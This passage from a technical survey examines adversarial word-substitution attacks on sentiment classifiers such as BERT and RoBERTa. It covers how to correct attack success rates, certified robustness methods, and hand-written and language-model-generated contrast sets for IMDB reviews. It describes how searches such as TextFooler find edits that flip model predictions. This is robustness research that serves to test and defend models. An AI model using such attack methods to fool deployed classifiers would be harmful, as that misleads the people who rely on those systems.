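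SEP-Attack selects edits that work on several models. This favours edits that exploit weaknesses the models share, but it also favours edits that change a review's correct label, because every good classifier should change its prediction when the sentiment really reverses. Human judgements of the edits are therefore particularly important, but the paper's main text does not report any.

### Why a search finds invalid edits

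The same problem affects searches against a single classifier. Suppose a program tries 1,000 replacements across many reviews, and 20 of them reverse the review's actual sentiment. A good classifier correctly changes its prediction for all 20. Suppose it also makes mistakes on 0.5% of the other 980, or about five. The program then reports about 25 successes, of which 20 are invalid. Invalid replacements make up 2% of those tried but about 80% of the successes. This share rises as the classifier becomes more robust.

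A random sample of everything the program tried would therefore give far too favourable a picture, so the readers have to check the edits that changed the prediction. Three early studies did this in different ways, and their results seem contradictory at first.

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT and the genetic attack on an LSTM. They tested both attacks on IMDB and TextFooler on two other review collections as well, using 1,000 examples from each dataset. They showed people the original and edited texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. Half of TextFooler's edits also increased the number of errors that a grammar checker found.

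Some edits clearly changed the reviewer's verdict. In one short review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new prediction.

Morris and colleagues then used further human ratings to set stricter limits. Their revised attack, TFAdjusted, kept TextFooler's search but required the new words and sentences to be closer to the originals, and rejected edits that failed the grammar check. Its success rate was under 20%, compared with over 80% for TextFooler. Training on TextFooler's edits lowered a model's accuracy, but training on TFAdjusted's did not. This also suggests that many of TextFooler's edits had wrong labels.

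Hauser and colleagues judged individual word replacements instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, but not on IMDB. For each of four attacks, crowd workers rated 100 replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, seeing each one in an 11-word stretch of text. A replacement counted as preserving the meaning if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

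| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE did worst despite having the strictest limit on sentence similarity, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a replacement is a synonym.

They called an edited text valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If *q* is the share of valid replacements and *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that replace *i* words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

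*p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …*

For TextFooler, *q* is 0.24, so an edit has a 24% chance of being valid with one replacement, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Across all its successful attacks, the estimated share of valid ones was about 4%. The share was slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid.

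The formula assumes that the replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but believe the assumption makes their estimate too generous, partly because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate. A greater problem for sentiment tests is that a replacement can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment. If "the waiter was rude" becomes "the server was impolite and slow", a reader could reject the replacement because the meaning has changed, even though the review is just as negative.

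In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked about sentiment directly, using IMDB reviews. They had 43 crowd workers try to change the predictions of a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted influential words and showed the new prediction after each change. The workers attacked 170 reviews, and the researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews.

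Other workers then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), averaging between three and four ratings per text. An average rating below 3 counted as negative and above 3 as positive. Among the edits that changed RoBERTa's prediction, 93% of TextFooler's kept the original sentiment, compared with only 58% of the human-made edits.

So almost all of TextFooler's edited reviews can be invalid if every substitution must preserve the meaning, even though most are valid if readers only have to recognise the sentiment. In the tests by Enhos and colleagues, TextFooler changed 14% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 32 words in a 230-word review. By Hauser and colleagues' formula, the chance that all 32 preserve the meaning is practically zero, but a long review usually has enough other evidence for a reader to recognise the verdict. For a sentiment test,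 the readers' judgements of sentiment that Mozes and colleagues collected are what matter. The stricter requirement of preserving the meaning matters more when the tester wants to claim that the edited reviews resemble what people write.

Enhos and colleagues had five English teachers classify 100 of the attacked texts as positive or negative. On average, the teachers chose the original label for 95.6 of them. The 22 judgments that differed from the original label were spread over different texts, so a majority chose the original label for every text. But the teachers rated the similarity between the edited and original texts at only 3.6 out of 5, and often called the edited versions "clunky" or "unnatural". They could not mark a text as mixed or unclear, so some of their agreement with the original labels may have come from guessing on texts that the edits had made ambiguous.

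### Correcting the attack success rate

A tester can correct an attack's success rate by not counting edits that changed a review's true label as successes. Suppose a classifier gets 180 of 200 original reviews right, and an attack changes its prediction for 120 of those 180. The reported success rate is 120/180, or 66.7%. Readers then find that 48 of the 120 successful edits (40%) changed the true label. That leaves 72 valid successes, so the corrected rate is 72/180, or 40%.

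The corrected rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share of successful edits that are valid. The 48 originals with invalid edits stay in the denominator because the attack was run on them and found no valid edit. Dropping them would give 72/132, or 54.5%, which is a different and less useful measure.

Data from Mozes and colleagues allow the same calculation for IMDB. They divided the number of successful attacks by the number of all attacked reviews, so the corrected figures use the same denominator.

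| Source of the edits | Reported success | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Corrected success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |

The correction moves the crowd workers from above BAE and the genetic attack in the ranking to below both. Their failed attempts kept the original sentiment 90% of the time, compared with 58% for their successes. This gap is expected from the selection problem, since many of their edits apparently changed the prediction by changing the sentiment. TextFooler's rate barely changes, so this RoBERTa classifier was easy to fool with replacements that left the sentiment recognisable. The title of Hauser and colleagues' paper is therefore too optimistic for IMDB, at least if robustness only requires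 the right sentiment label.

The corrected rate is still only an estimate of how vulnerable the classifier is. An attack normally stops at its first success, so if that edit is invalid, nobody knows whether the search would have found a valid one later. A tester can find out by rejecting the invalid edit and letting the search continue. This takes a lot of reading, but it is practical for a few dozen reviews. The tester could instead tighten the constraints, but a strict automatic filter will also discard valid edits. Morris and colleagues set limits of 0.90 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements with lower scores.

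The readers can follow the same blind procedure as for rule-based edits, and they shouldn't know the classifier's prediction either. An edit they call "mixed" or "impossible to tell" shouldn't count as a valid success. Many edits will contain strange words, so readers may guess which reviews the program changed, but they can still judge each review's verdict without knowing the prediction.

The tester should report:

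- the number of originals and how many the classifier got right;
- the source of the replacements and every similarity limit;
- the maximum number of queries and the share of words changed;
- the success rate before and after correction.

The tester also has to run the search separately against each classifier in a comparison. Edits found by attacking BERT all make BERT fail, because the program selected them for that. If the tester gives the same edits to an LSTM, the LSTM will look better even if it has just as many weaknesses. Enhos and colleagues found that the most effective replacement for a word differed between BERT and two older kinds of network. If all the classifiers must be tested on the same edits, it is fairer to pool equal numbers of valid edits found against each classifier, and to report the results separately for each of these groups.

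### Certifying every combination

When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed a combination of substitutions that would have worked. Checking every combination would show which, but there are far too many. If ten words in a review have five substitutes each, each word has six options, counting the original, so the review has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. Jia and colleagues calculated that a typical IMDB review had 10³¹ versions under their substitution lists, and that one review had 10²⁷¹.

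Certification avoids testing every combination of substitutions by calculating a limit on how much any combination could change the classifier's score. The method is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. Suppose the word weights in the running example add up to 1.2, the classifier labels any total above zero "positive", and four of the words have substitutes.

| Word | Its weight | Lowest weight among its substitutes | Largest possible loss |
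| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| watch | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| thin | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| drag | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

If only the first three words can change, the losses add up to at most 1.0. The total can't fall below 0.2, so no combination of substitutes can change the positive prediction, and the review is certified. If "drag" can change too, the losses can reach 1.3 and the total could fall to −0.1, so certification fails. In a linear model the words don't interact, so this worst case is a real edit that changes the prediction. The calculation uses each substitute's weight only once, so ten words with five substitutes each require checking 50 weights instead of 60 million reviews.

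Neural networks are harder to check because their layers combine words. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each number in the network. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers. For each position in that list, the range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the original word and its substitutes. The method uses these ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and so on up to the final score. To multiply two ranges, it calculates the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. If the whole range of the final score lies on the correct side of the threshold, no permitted combination of substitutions can change the prediction.

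These ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If a number lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. A review that fails certification may therefore still be safe, but one that passes is certain to be safe against the listed substitutions.

To get useful ranges, Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers for certification by minimising a weighted average of the ordinary training loss and an upper limit on the loss for the worst combination of substitutions. They began with narrow ranges around each original word and gradually widened them. They also let the network adjust its word vectors so that a word and its substitutes fitted into a smaller box.

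Classifiers with certified training were 75% accurate on IMDB reviews with adversarially chosen word substitutions, compared with 35% for classifiers trained on additional edited reviews and 8% for those trained normally. The additional reviews can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of substitutions, which may explain why they helped much less.

The improvement comes with lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a convolutional network scored 81.7% on unedited IMDB reviews after interval training and 89.7% after normal training. A bidirectional LSTM scored 77.6% and 89.1%, respectively. Measuring only accuracy under attack would miss this loss of 8 to 12 points.

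### Bounding the classifier's sensitivity

Bouri and Saoud propose a less expensive method, the Growth Bound Matrix. Each entry *M(i,j)* in the matrix is an upper limit on how fast output *i* can change when input *j* changes. If a substitution changes each input *j* by *δ(j)*, then output *i* can't change by more than

*M(i,1)|δ(1)| + M(i,2)|δ(2)| + …*

This is the same idea as adding up the possible losses in the linear example. Training adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss, which pushes the network to react less to any change in its input. One training pass for the LSTM took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes using interval bounds.

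On IMDB, the results were as follows. GA is the genetic attack, and PSO is the search method used in SememePSO.

| Classifier and training | Unedited reviews | PWWS | GA | PSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, normal | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| LSTM, interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| LSTM, growth bounds | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional network, growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |

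BERT with growth bounds kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. The growth bounds thus seem to improve accuracy under attack without the loss on unedited reviews. But the paper's introduction calls 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", and the table shows that this is the accuracy under the PSO attack. It is the share of reviews that one search failed to make the network misclassify, which can be much higher than the share proved robust. The same network scored only 76.8% under PWWS, so 84.3% can't be its accuracy against every word substitution.

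A later method also limits how quickly the network's sensitivity changes, since a network that reacts little to one replacement may react strongly to several together. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report 86.1%, 85.6% and 92.4% for an LSTM under the same three attacks, calculated only on reviews that the classifier had got right before the attack. These results are clearly higher than the growth-bound figures that they copied from the 2025 paper for comparison. That paper describes its test reviews only as a random sample, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

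If the older figures include all reviews, a fair comparison requires multiplying the new ones by the new classifier's accuracy on unedited reviews, 88.4%. This gives about 76%, 76% and 82%, slightly below the older results of 76.8%, 77.8% and 84.3%, so the new method would bring no improvement on IMDB. In a separate tuning experiment in the same paper, the LSTM's best result under PWWS was also 82.0%, not 86.1%. The claimed gain is doubtful until someone tests both methods on the same reviews.

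The mathematical guarantee is also incomplete, because Bouri and colleagues calculate their limit only for the LSTM's last step in each direction. That doesn't limit the effect of replacing a word hundreds of steps earlier, since the change can grow over the steps in between. The attack results suggest that the training still makes the network more stable, but a proof for a whole review would have to cover every step.

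### What a certificate leaves out

Even a complete certificate applies only to the substitution list used to calculate it. An attacker can choose a word that isn't on the list, and Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The certificate also doesn't cover typos, added sentences, deleted words or paraphrases, so a certified classifier still needs to be tested on those. Each certificate applies to a single review, so if 70% of a test set is certified, the guarantee holds only for those reviews, and 70% is an estimate of the share of new reviews that could be certified.

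The list of allowed substitutions can also be too broad. Jia and colleagues illustrate their method with a list that lets "best" become "better". One such change rarely matters, but a certificate covers every combination of changes, including versions of a review in which every word of praise is weaker. Some of those versions may no longer be favourable, but a certified classifier must still label them "positive", so the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues described this conflict between invariance and sensitivity for images, and a higher certified accuracy can make it worse.

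Before relying on a certificate, a tester can apply the combination of substitutions that gives each certified review its lowest score under a simple linear model, then ask readers whether the result is positive or negative. If they no longer choose the original label, the substitution list is too broad and the certificate for that review shouldn't count. The tester should also run the certified classifier on reviews with small edits that reverse their sentiment, since training a classifier to ignore substitutions can make it less sensitive to real changes in meaning.

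## Writing contrast sets by hand

Testing a classifier's sensitivity requires edits that reverse a review's correct label but leave most of the text unchanged. Automatic negation often fails to do this, so researchers have had people write the edits.

### Why an ordinary test set misses these failures

In their 2020 paper on contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues start from what they call systematic gaps, meaning kinds of text that belong to the task but are missing from the dataset. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment pairs, where one sentence follows from the other, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences happened not to use them there. A classifier can learn to rule out entailment whenever "cat" appears. The same workers wrote the test set, so it has the same gap and the rule works there too.

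Gardner and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. A winding line separates the correct labels, but the dataset has points from only a few regions, where a straight line separates them too. The test points come from the same regions, so the straight line also labels them correctly. Points from the empty regions would expose the mistake, but language varies in too many ways for anyone to fill every gap. They instead pick one test point and add new points close around it. If the winding line passes through this small area and the straight line doesn't, the straight line will mislabel some of the new points.

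The dividing line between labels is usually called the decision boundary. A line is hard to picture for texts, so Gardner and colleagues define the boundary as the set of all possible texts with their correct labels. The local decision boundary around an original review *x* is then

*{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}*

where *d* measures how much two texts differ, *ε* is the largest difference allowed, and *y′* is the correct label of *x′*. In words, it is every text close to the original, together with its correct label. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually of texts whose label differs from the original's.

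The definition doesn't specify *d*. Gardner and colleagues let experts judge what counts as a small edit, which avoids the problems of counting changed words.

Small edits matter because they leave the accidental cues in the review. Suppose an edited review has the same genre, actors and plot summary as the original but the opposite verdict. A classifier that relies only on those cues must give both versions the same label. It will therefore get exactly one review right in every such pair, for an accuracy of 50%, however well it does on ordinary reviews.

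Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one, because nobody can write every text close to an original, and a classifier that handles one edit may fail on another. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on how well a classifier follows the correct decision boundary near the originals.

### How crowd workers revised 2,500 reviews

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers had to live in the United States and have completed at least 500 tasks, with an approval rate above 97%. The researchers dropped the longest fifth of the reviews in IMDB's training half and drew 2,500 from the remaining 20,000, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

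Two workers revised each review under the three rules about the label, coherence and needless changes. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, or roughly $7.80 an hour based on the five minutes or so that a revision took in pilot tests.

The researchers then spent four weeks reading the revisions. They rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. For 60 reviews they approved neither revision. If rejections had been random, about one review in 2,500 would have lost both revisions, so some reviews were probably much harder to reverse than others. Dropping these reviews makes the collection slightly easier. For each of the other 2,440 reviews, Kaushik and colleagues picked one approved revision at random, then divided the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

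They found eight common kinds of edit.

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | a "deep" and "realistic" (who are they kidding?) view |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape" | "predictable landscape" |
| Replacing a modifier | "captivating" | "mind numbing" |
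| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | the same, plus "(or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

Few of these would reverse a whole review alone, and workers combined them. They also relied heavily on ordinary opinion words. When they made a negative review positive, they most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best".

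Kaushik and colleagues also compared the two revisions of each review. They divided the number of positions where both workers had replaced or inserted words by the number where at least one had. The average was 25.5%, so two workers who each changed ten positions would have about four in common. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

A review has no single minimal edit. A long review expresses its verdict in many places, and each editor chooses which ones to change. A classifier that fails on one worker's revision might have passed on another's, so a single pair is weak evidence of how robust the classifier is.

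### How experts edited the same reviews

Gardner and colleagues edited 588 of these reviews again, 488 from the test set and 100 from the validation set, to compare the two kinds of editor. Three researchers spent about 70 hours writing and checking the edits, about seven minutes per review. The rules were much the same, except that the edited reviews also had to be factually consistent.

One of the original reviews is short and negative. The writer had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper", was "extremely tolerant", and felt "quite sick" by the end. The editor changed two of the 35 words, replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy". The edited version still mentions the bad review in the paper, so a classifier now has to recognise that the newspaper's opinion isn't the writer's.

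Gardner and colleagues prefer experts because the people who know a dataset best know which abilities it is supposed to test, and this is hard to explain to crowd workers in short instructions. They also advise against editing by rule, since a program that could reliably change a review's sentiment label would already have to be able to recognize sentiment. Ideally, a dataset's creators would write the contrast sets before its release. The IMDB edits came nine years after the dataset, when researchers already knew roughly what its classifiers got wrong, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge can bias the edits.

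All the originals in both published collections come from the training half of IMDB, so a classifier trained on the standard 25,000 training reviews has already been trained on them and their labels. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), a study of automatic edits, reports that a ready-made RoBERTa classifier scored 98.0% on the originals and 93.4% on the crowd revisions. The first score is higher than RoBERTa's usual score on IMDB, which may be because the classifier was trained on the same reviews. Testers can avoid this problem by removing these reviews from the training data or making new pairs from the test half.

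### Accuracy of classifiers trained on original reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on original reviews only, and tested each on the 488 test reviews and their crowd revisions.

| Classifier | 1,707 training reviews: originals | Revised | 19,000 training reviews: originals | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 60.9% |
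| LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 86.5% | 64.3% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The SVM responds to the edits, even though its 51.0% accuracy is close to chance. If it ignored them, it would keep its old answers and be right only on the 20% of reviews whose originals it got wrong. To reach 51.0%, it must have changed its prediction for at least 31% of the reviews. Words like "dreadful" do affect its predictions, but the unchanged words often outweigh them.

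With eleven times as many training reviews, every classifier did better on the original reviews, but Naive Bayes and the ELMo model did slightly worse on the revised ones. BERT improved on both, though the difference between its two scores barely shrank, from 5.2 points to 4.9. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about gaps in the data, because additional reviews from the same source have the same gaps.

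Part of the difference may come from how Kaushik and colleagues split the data. Maas and colleagues had kept all reviews of a film in the same half of IMDB, but the 2,440 reviews all come from one half and were apparently split at random, so reviews of the same film could be in both the training and the test set. The names of actors and characters would then help a classifier on the original reviews and mislead it on the revised ones.

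BERT did worse on the expert edits. Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT setup and training data as Kaushik and colleagues, and the model scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits. The score on the originals suggests that they used the larger training set.

To check whether the edits were simply confusing, they also had members of the team label at least 100 originals and one edit of each. Nobody labelled edits they had written. The team members scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. BERT matched them on the originals but was almost ten points behind on the edits. However, with a sample as small as 100 pairs, the human result is compatible with a drop of as much as 7 points, so unclear edits could still account for some of BERT's errors.

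### Do experts write harder edits?

BERT scored 88.3% on the crowd revisions and 84.2% on the expert edits. The 4.1-point difference is about 20 reviews out of 488. Assuming the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so chance alone could explain the difference. The scores also come from two separately trained copies of BERT, and training the same model twice can easily change its accuracy by a point.

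A better comparison tests the same classifier on both sets. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from original reviews. They trained it 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

| Test set (488 reviews each) | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Originals | 93.2% |
| Crowd revisions | 92.1% |
| Expert edits | 86.9% |

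The gap between the crowd and expert sets is 5.2 points. Averaging over 30 runs practically rules out luck in training as the cause, but not luck in which reviews and edits are in the sets. The margin of error from the choice of reviews and edits is at most about 4 points, and probably less because both sets start from the same originals. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the experts' edits seem harder for these classifiers.

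Two other comparisons also found lower accuracy on the expert set, but they add little evidence. Treviso and colleagues trained a different classifier on IMDB five times, and it averaged 91.4% on the revised set and 88.5% on the expert set. But their revised set has about twice as many tokens as one would expect from 488 reviews, so it probably includes the originals. Howard and colleagues tested a classifier trained on Yelp reviews on single sentences from both collections. It scored 77.6% on the crowd sentences and 67.5% on the expert ones. But the expert set had almost twice as many sentences, which suggests that they were selected differently, perhaps with more that express no opinion.

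The most likely reason for the gap is that crowd workers replaced more of the sentiment than the experts did. Treviso and colleagues had two doctoral students rate 50 crowd revisions without knowing who or what had written them. The revisions averaged 4.60 out of 5 for validity and 4.36 for naturalness. The students were told to give full marks for validity only if every phrase clearly suggested the new label, so a favourable review that still mentioned a bad newspaper review would lose marks even if its own verdict was clear. The high average therefore suggests that few crowd revisions kept much conflicting sentiment, and reviews without conflicting sentiment are easy to classify. This explanation is still a guess, because the students didn't rate the expert edits.

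Harder edits could also be worse if their labels are less clear. The human score of 93.9% is reassuring, but nobody in that test labelled the crowd revisions, so it can't show that the two sets are equally clear. The comparison does show that accuracy on a contrast set depends on the editors as well as the classifier, so a score of 88% on one team's edits doesn't mean a better classifier than 84% on another's.

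### A protocol for new edits

The following steps combine the advice of Gardner and colleagues with precautions against the problems above.

1. List the phenomena to test before editing anything. For film reviews, the list could include plain opinion words, negation, a "but" that decides the verdict, sarcasm, disappointed expectations, other people's opinions and typed ratings. Read some of the originals first, because a contrast set should contain the same phenomena as the original test set and not introduce new difficulties.
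2. Assign a phenomenon to each original that offers a chance to use it. Otherwise editors will drift towards the easiest method, which is to replace "great" with "awful".
3. Keep the classifier out of the loop. An editor who can see its predictions will start to write edits that exploit its particular weaknesses, as an automatic attack does. Gardner and colleagues allow a few trial edits with a model to decide which phenomena deserve attention, provided this is separate from the real editing.
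4. Reverse the verdict and change nothing else. Leave minor complaints in a favourable review and minor praise in an unfavourable one. When the edit is finished, undo each change in turn. If the review is still coherent and clearly has the new verdict without that change, leave it out.
5. Read the whole review again for leftovers, such as a rating, a title or a closing "highly recommended".
6. Tag the edit with its phenomena while the reason for each change is fresh. Sorting failures into types afterwards invites the tester to invent categories that fit them.
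7. Have two readers judge the edited review blind, and keep it only if both choose the intended label.

Tagging edits by type helps testers identify what a classifier gets wrong. The IMDB edits have no published scores by type, but Gardner and colleagues tagged 100 edits of DROP, a set of questions about numbers and events in a text. The model they tested scored 67.5 on questions with additional reasoning steps and 47.3 on questions where the order of events had changed. Only about 25 edits changed the order of events, so even a difference this large is uncertain, and testers need far more edits of a given type to get reliable results for it.

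"Blind" checking can mean several things. The researchers who approved the crowd revisions presumably knew the intended label, since it was always the opposite of the original's. The students in the study by Treviso and colleagues didn't know where each edit came from, but they saw the original and its label, so they could work out the intended label too. Howard and colleagues hid both the source and the intended label when they checked samples of automatic edits, which is much stricter. Hiding the label matters because a reader who expects a negative review can easily read an ambiguous text as negative.

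Besides hiding the label from readers, the tester should mix in unedited reviews, as with rule-based edits, so that readers can't assume every text is an edit. An editor can repair a rejected edit once, but new readers must then check the repaired version. The tester should also report how many edits failed for each phenomenon, because sarcasm will probably fail more often than plain opinion words, which would leave too little sarcasm in the final set.

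Gardner and colleagues spent seven minutes per review, including their own checks. At that rate, 500 edits take about 58 hours, and using two blind readers for every edit will take longer.

### Reversing the running example

The original review is "The plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, but the cast is superb and I would watch it again. 8/10." An editor who has to make it negative might write these versions in turn.

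| Version | Edited review | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, but the cast is dreadful and I would watch it again. 8/10. | Incoherent |
| B | The plot is thin, the horror scenes drag, the cast is dreadful and I would never watch it again. 8/10. | Contradictory rating |
| C | The plot is thin, the horror scenes drag, the cast is dreadful and I would never watch it again. 3/10. | Valid |
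| D | The plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, so although the cast is superb, I would not watch it again. 3/10. | Valid |

Version A replaces only the main opinion word. The word "but" now connects two complaints to a third, and the writer still wants to see the film again. The edit is small, but no competent reader could give the edited review a definite label.

Version B fixes the prose but leaves "8/10" at the end. This mistake is easy to make in a long review, where the rating may come several paragraphs after the last edited sentence. Language models also make it. *RATE* (2024), a study that uses automatic rewrites of IMDB reviews, includes a review whose writer gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst. The rewrite calls it the best film but keeps the 2.

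The intended label is "negative", so a classifier that gives weight to the leftover rating fails and one that follows the prose passes, even though the text supports both answers. About 12% of IMDB reviews contain a rating, which is 60 in a set of 500. If editors forgot to change a third of them, 20 pairs would be faulty, or 4% of the set. That is about as large as the difference between BERT's scores on the crowd and expert edits. Blind readers should catch many of these cases, but it is simpler to search the finished edits for ratings again and check every number that hasn't changed.

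Version C is a valid edit, and its tags would be "opinion word", "negation" and "rating". However, a classifier could label both the original and the edit correctly from the rating alone. Deleting the rating from both texts creates a second pair that tests for this. A classifier that passes on the first pair but fails on the second depends on the rating. The second pair should be a separate test, because counting both pairs in the main score would give the review double weight.

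Version D is also negative, but it keeps "superb" and both original complaints. Apart from the rating, only the connecting words and "not" have changed, so a bag-of-words model has little evidence of the change. The tags would be "deciding clause", "negation" and "rating". Some readers may find the verdict milder than in C, and if either reader calls it mixed, the edit has to be discarded.

C and D are both small, valid edits of the same review, and a classifier could easily pass C and fail D. An editor in a hurry will usually write C. If the list of phenomena requires some edits like D, the set will also test whether a classifier can follow an argument to its conclusion when the opinion words haven't changed.

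## Generating contrast sets with language models

Writing 500 edits by hand takes about 58 hours, which is a reason to have a program write them. Gardner and colleagues object that a program able to do this reliably would already have to recognise sentiment. This is a strong argument against a program working alone. It is weaker when the program is a much larger model than the classifier under test, or when people read the edits, because the program then only has to succeed often enough to justify the time spent reading.

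### From antonyms to prompts

The simplest method replaces opinion words with their opposites. To find those words, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, trained a linear classifier and kept the words with the largest weights. For each word, they looked for two training texts with opposite labels that were almost identical after removing one high-weight word from each. For example, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match with a similarity of 0.977. If a word's best match scored above 0.95, they treated the word as a cause of the label. They then replaced every causal word in the review with an antonym whose weight had the opposite sign, and reversed the review's label.

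Nobody checked that label. For example, Howard and colleagues quote a complaint about a film version of *Wuthering Heights* that says it's "amazing they had the guts" to use the title. The antonym program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive", but the sentence is still a complaint.

Polyjuice (Wu et al., 2021) gives the user more control. The user marks the part of a sentence that may change and adds a control code for the kind of change, such as negation, and a fine-tuned language model fills the gap. Polyjuice doesn't aim at a particular label, so people have to label its output. Howard and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB sentences. It scored 84.7% on human-labelled Polyjuice edits of SST-2 sentences, compared with 90.3% on ordinary SST-2 sentences. They had no human-labelled Polyjuice edits for IMDB.

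Automatic edits also tend to repeat the same few changes. *CORE* (Dixit et al., 2022) aims for more variety by looking up how real reviewers express the opposite opinion.

1. They trained a search model on the 1,707 training pairs from Kaushik and colleagues. Training moved each review's vector towards that of its reversed version and away from those of its paraphrases.
2. They split film reviews from Amazon and IMDB, along with Yelp reviews, into about 8 million sentences, because searching whole reviews worked badly.
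3. For the sentences in a review that expressed an opinion, the search model retrieved sentences with the opposite sentiment.
4. GPT-3 received the review, the main words of the retrieved sentences, the instructions that the crowd workers had followed, and four worked examples.

One of their reviews advises readers not to watch a film "unless you like such a low class torture". Without the retrieved words, GPT-3 produced "watch it unless you don't like such a high class torture", which only partly reverses the sentiment. With them, it produced "definitely watch it if you like such a high class production".

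Howard and colleagues generated new sentences instead of making minimal edits. They used two copies of GPT-2, one fine-tuned only on positive film sentences and the other only on negative ones. A program picks out the phrases in the original that name things, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and leaves out the opinion words. The copy trained on the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence, using a search for the most likely wording that penalises versions missing any of those phrases. In the version of the method that stays closest to the original, the new sentence also starts with the longest neutral opening of the old one. In one example, a writer who "can't wait to buy" a game becomes one who "can't recommend it".

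Howard and colleagues checked 50 of these edits blind and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. The antonym methods did even worse. They concluded that such edits are not reliable enough for evaluation. Yet adding them to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the expert contrast set from 86.9% to 90.9%, so wrong labels evidently do far less harm in training than in testing.

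Newer models can often generate contrast sets from instructions alone. FIZLE, the method in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), first prompts a model to identify the words that determine the label, then prompts it to use them in writing a version with the opposite label. On IMDB, classifier accuracy was 87.3% on edits by Llama 2 7B, 84.8% on edits by Llama 2 13B and 89.8% on edits by Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was measured against the intended label, so it's unclear whether the Llama 2 13B edits were harder to classify or just failed to reverse the sentiment more often. If 15% of the edits had kept their old sentiment, a perfect classifier would have scored 85%.

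Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* that task guidelines in the instruction are important, but that asking the model to reason step by step doesn't always help.

### Measuring the quality of an edit

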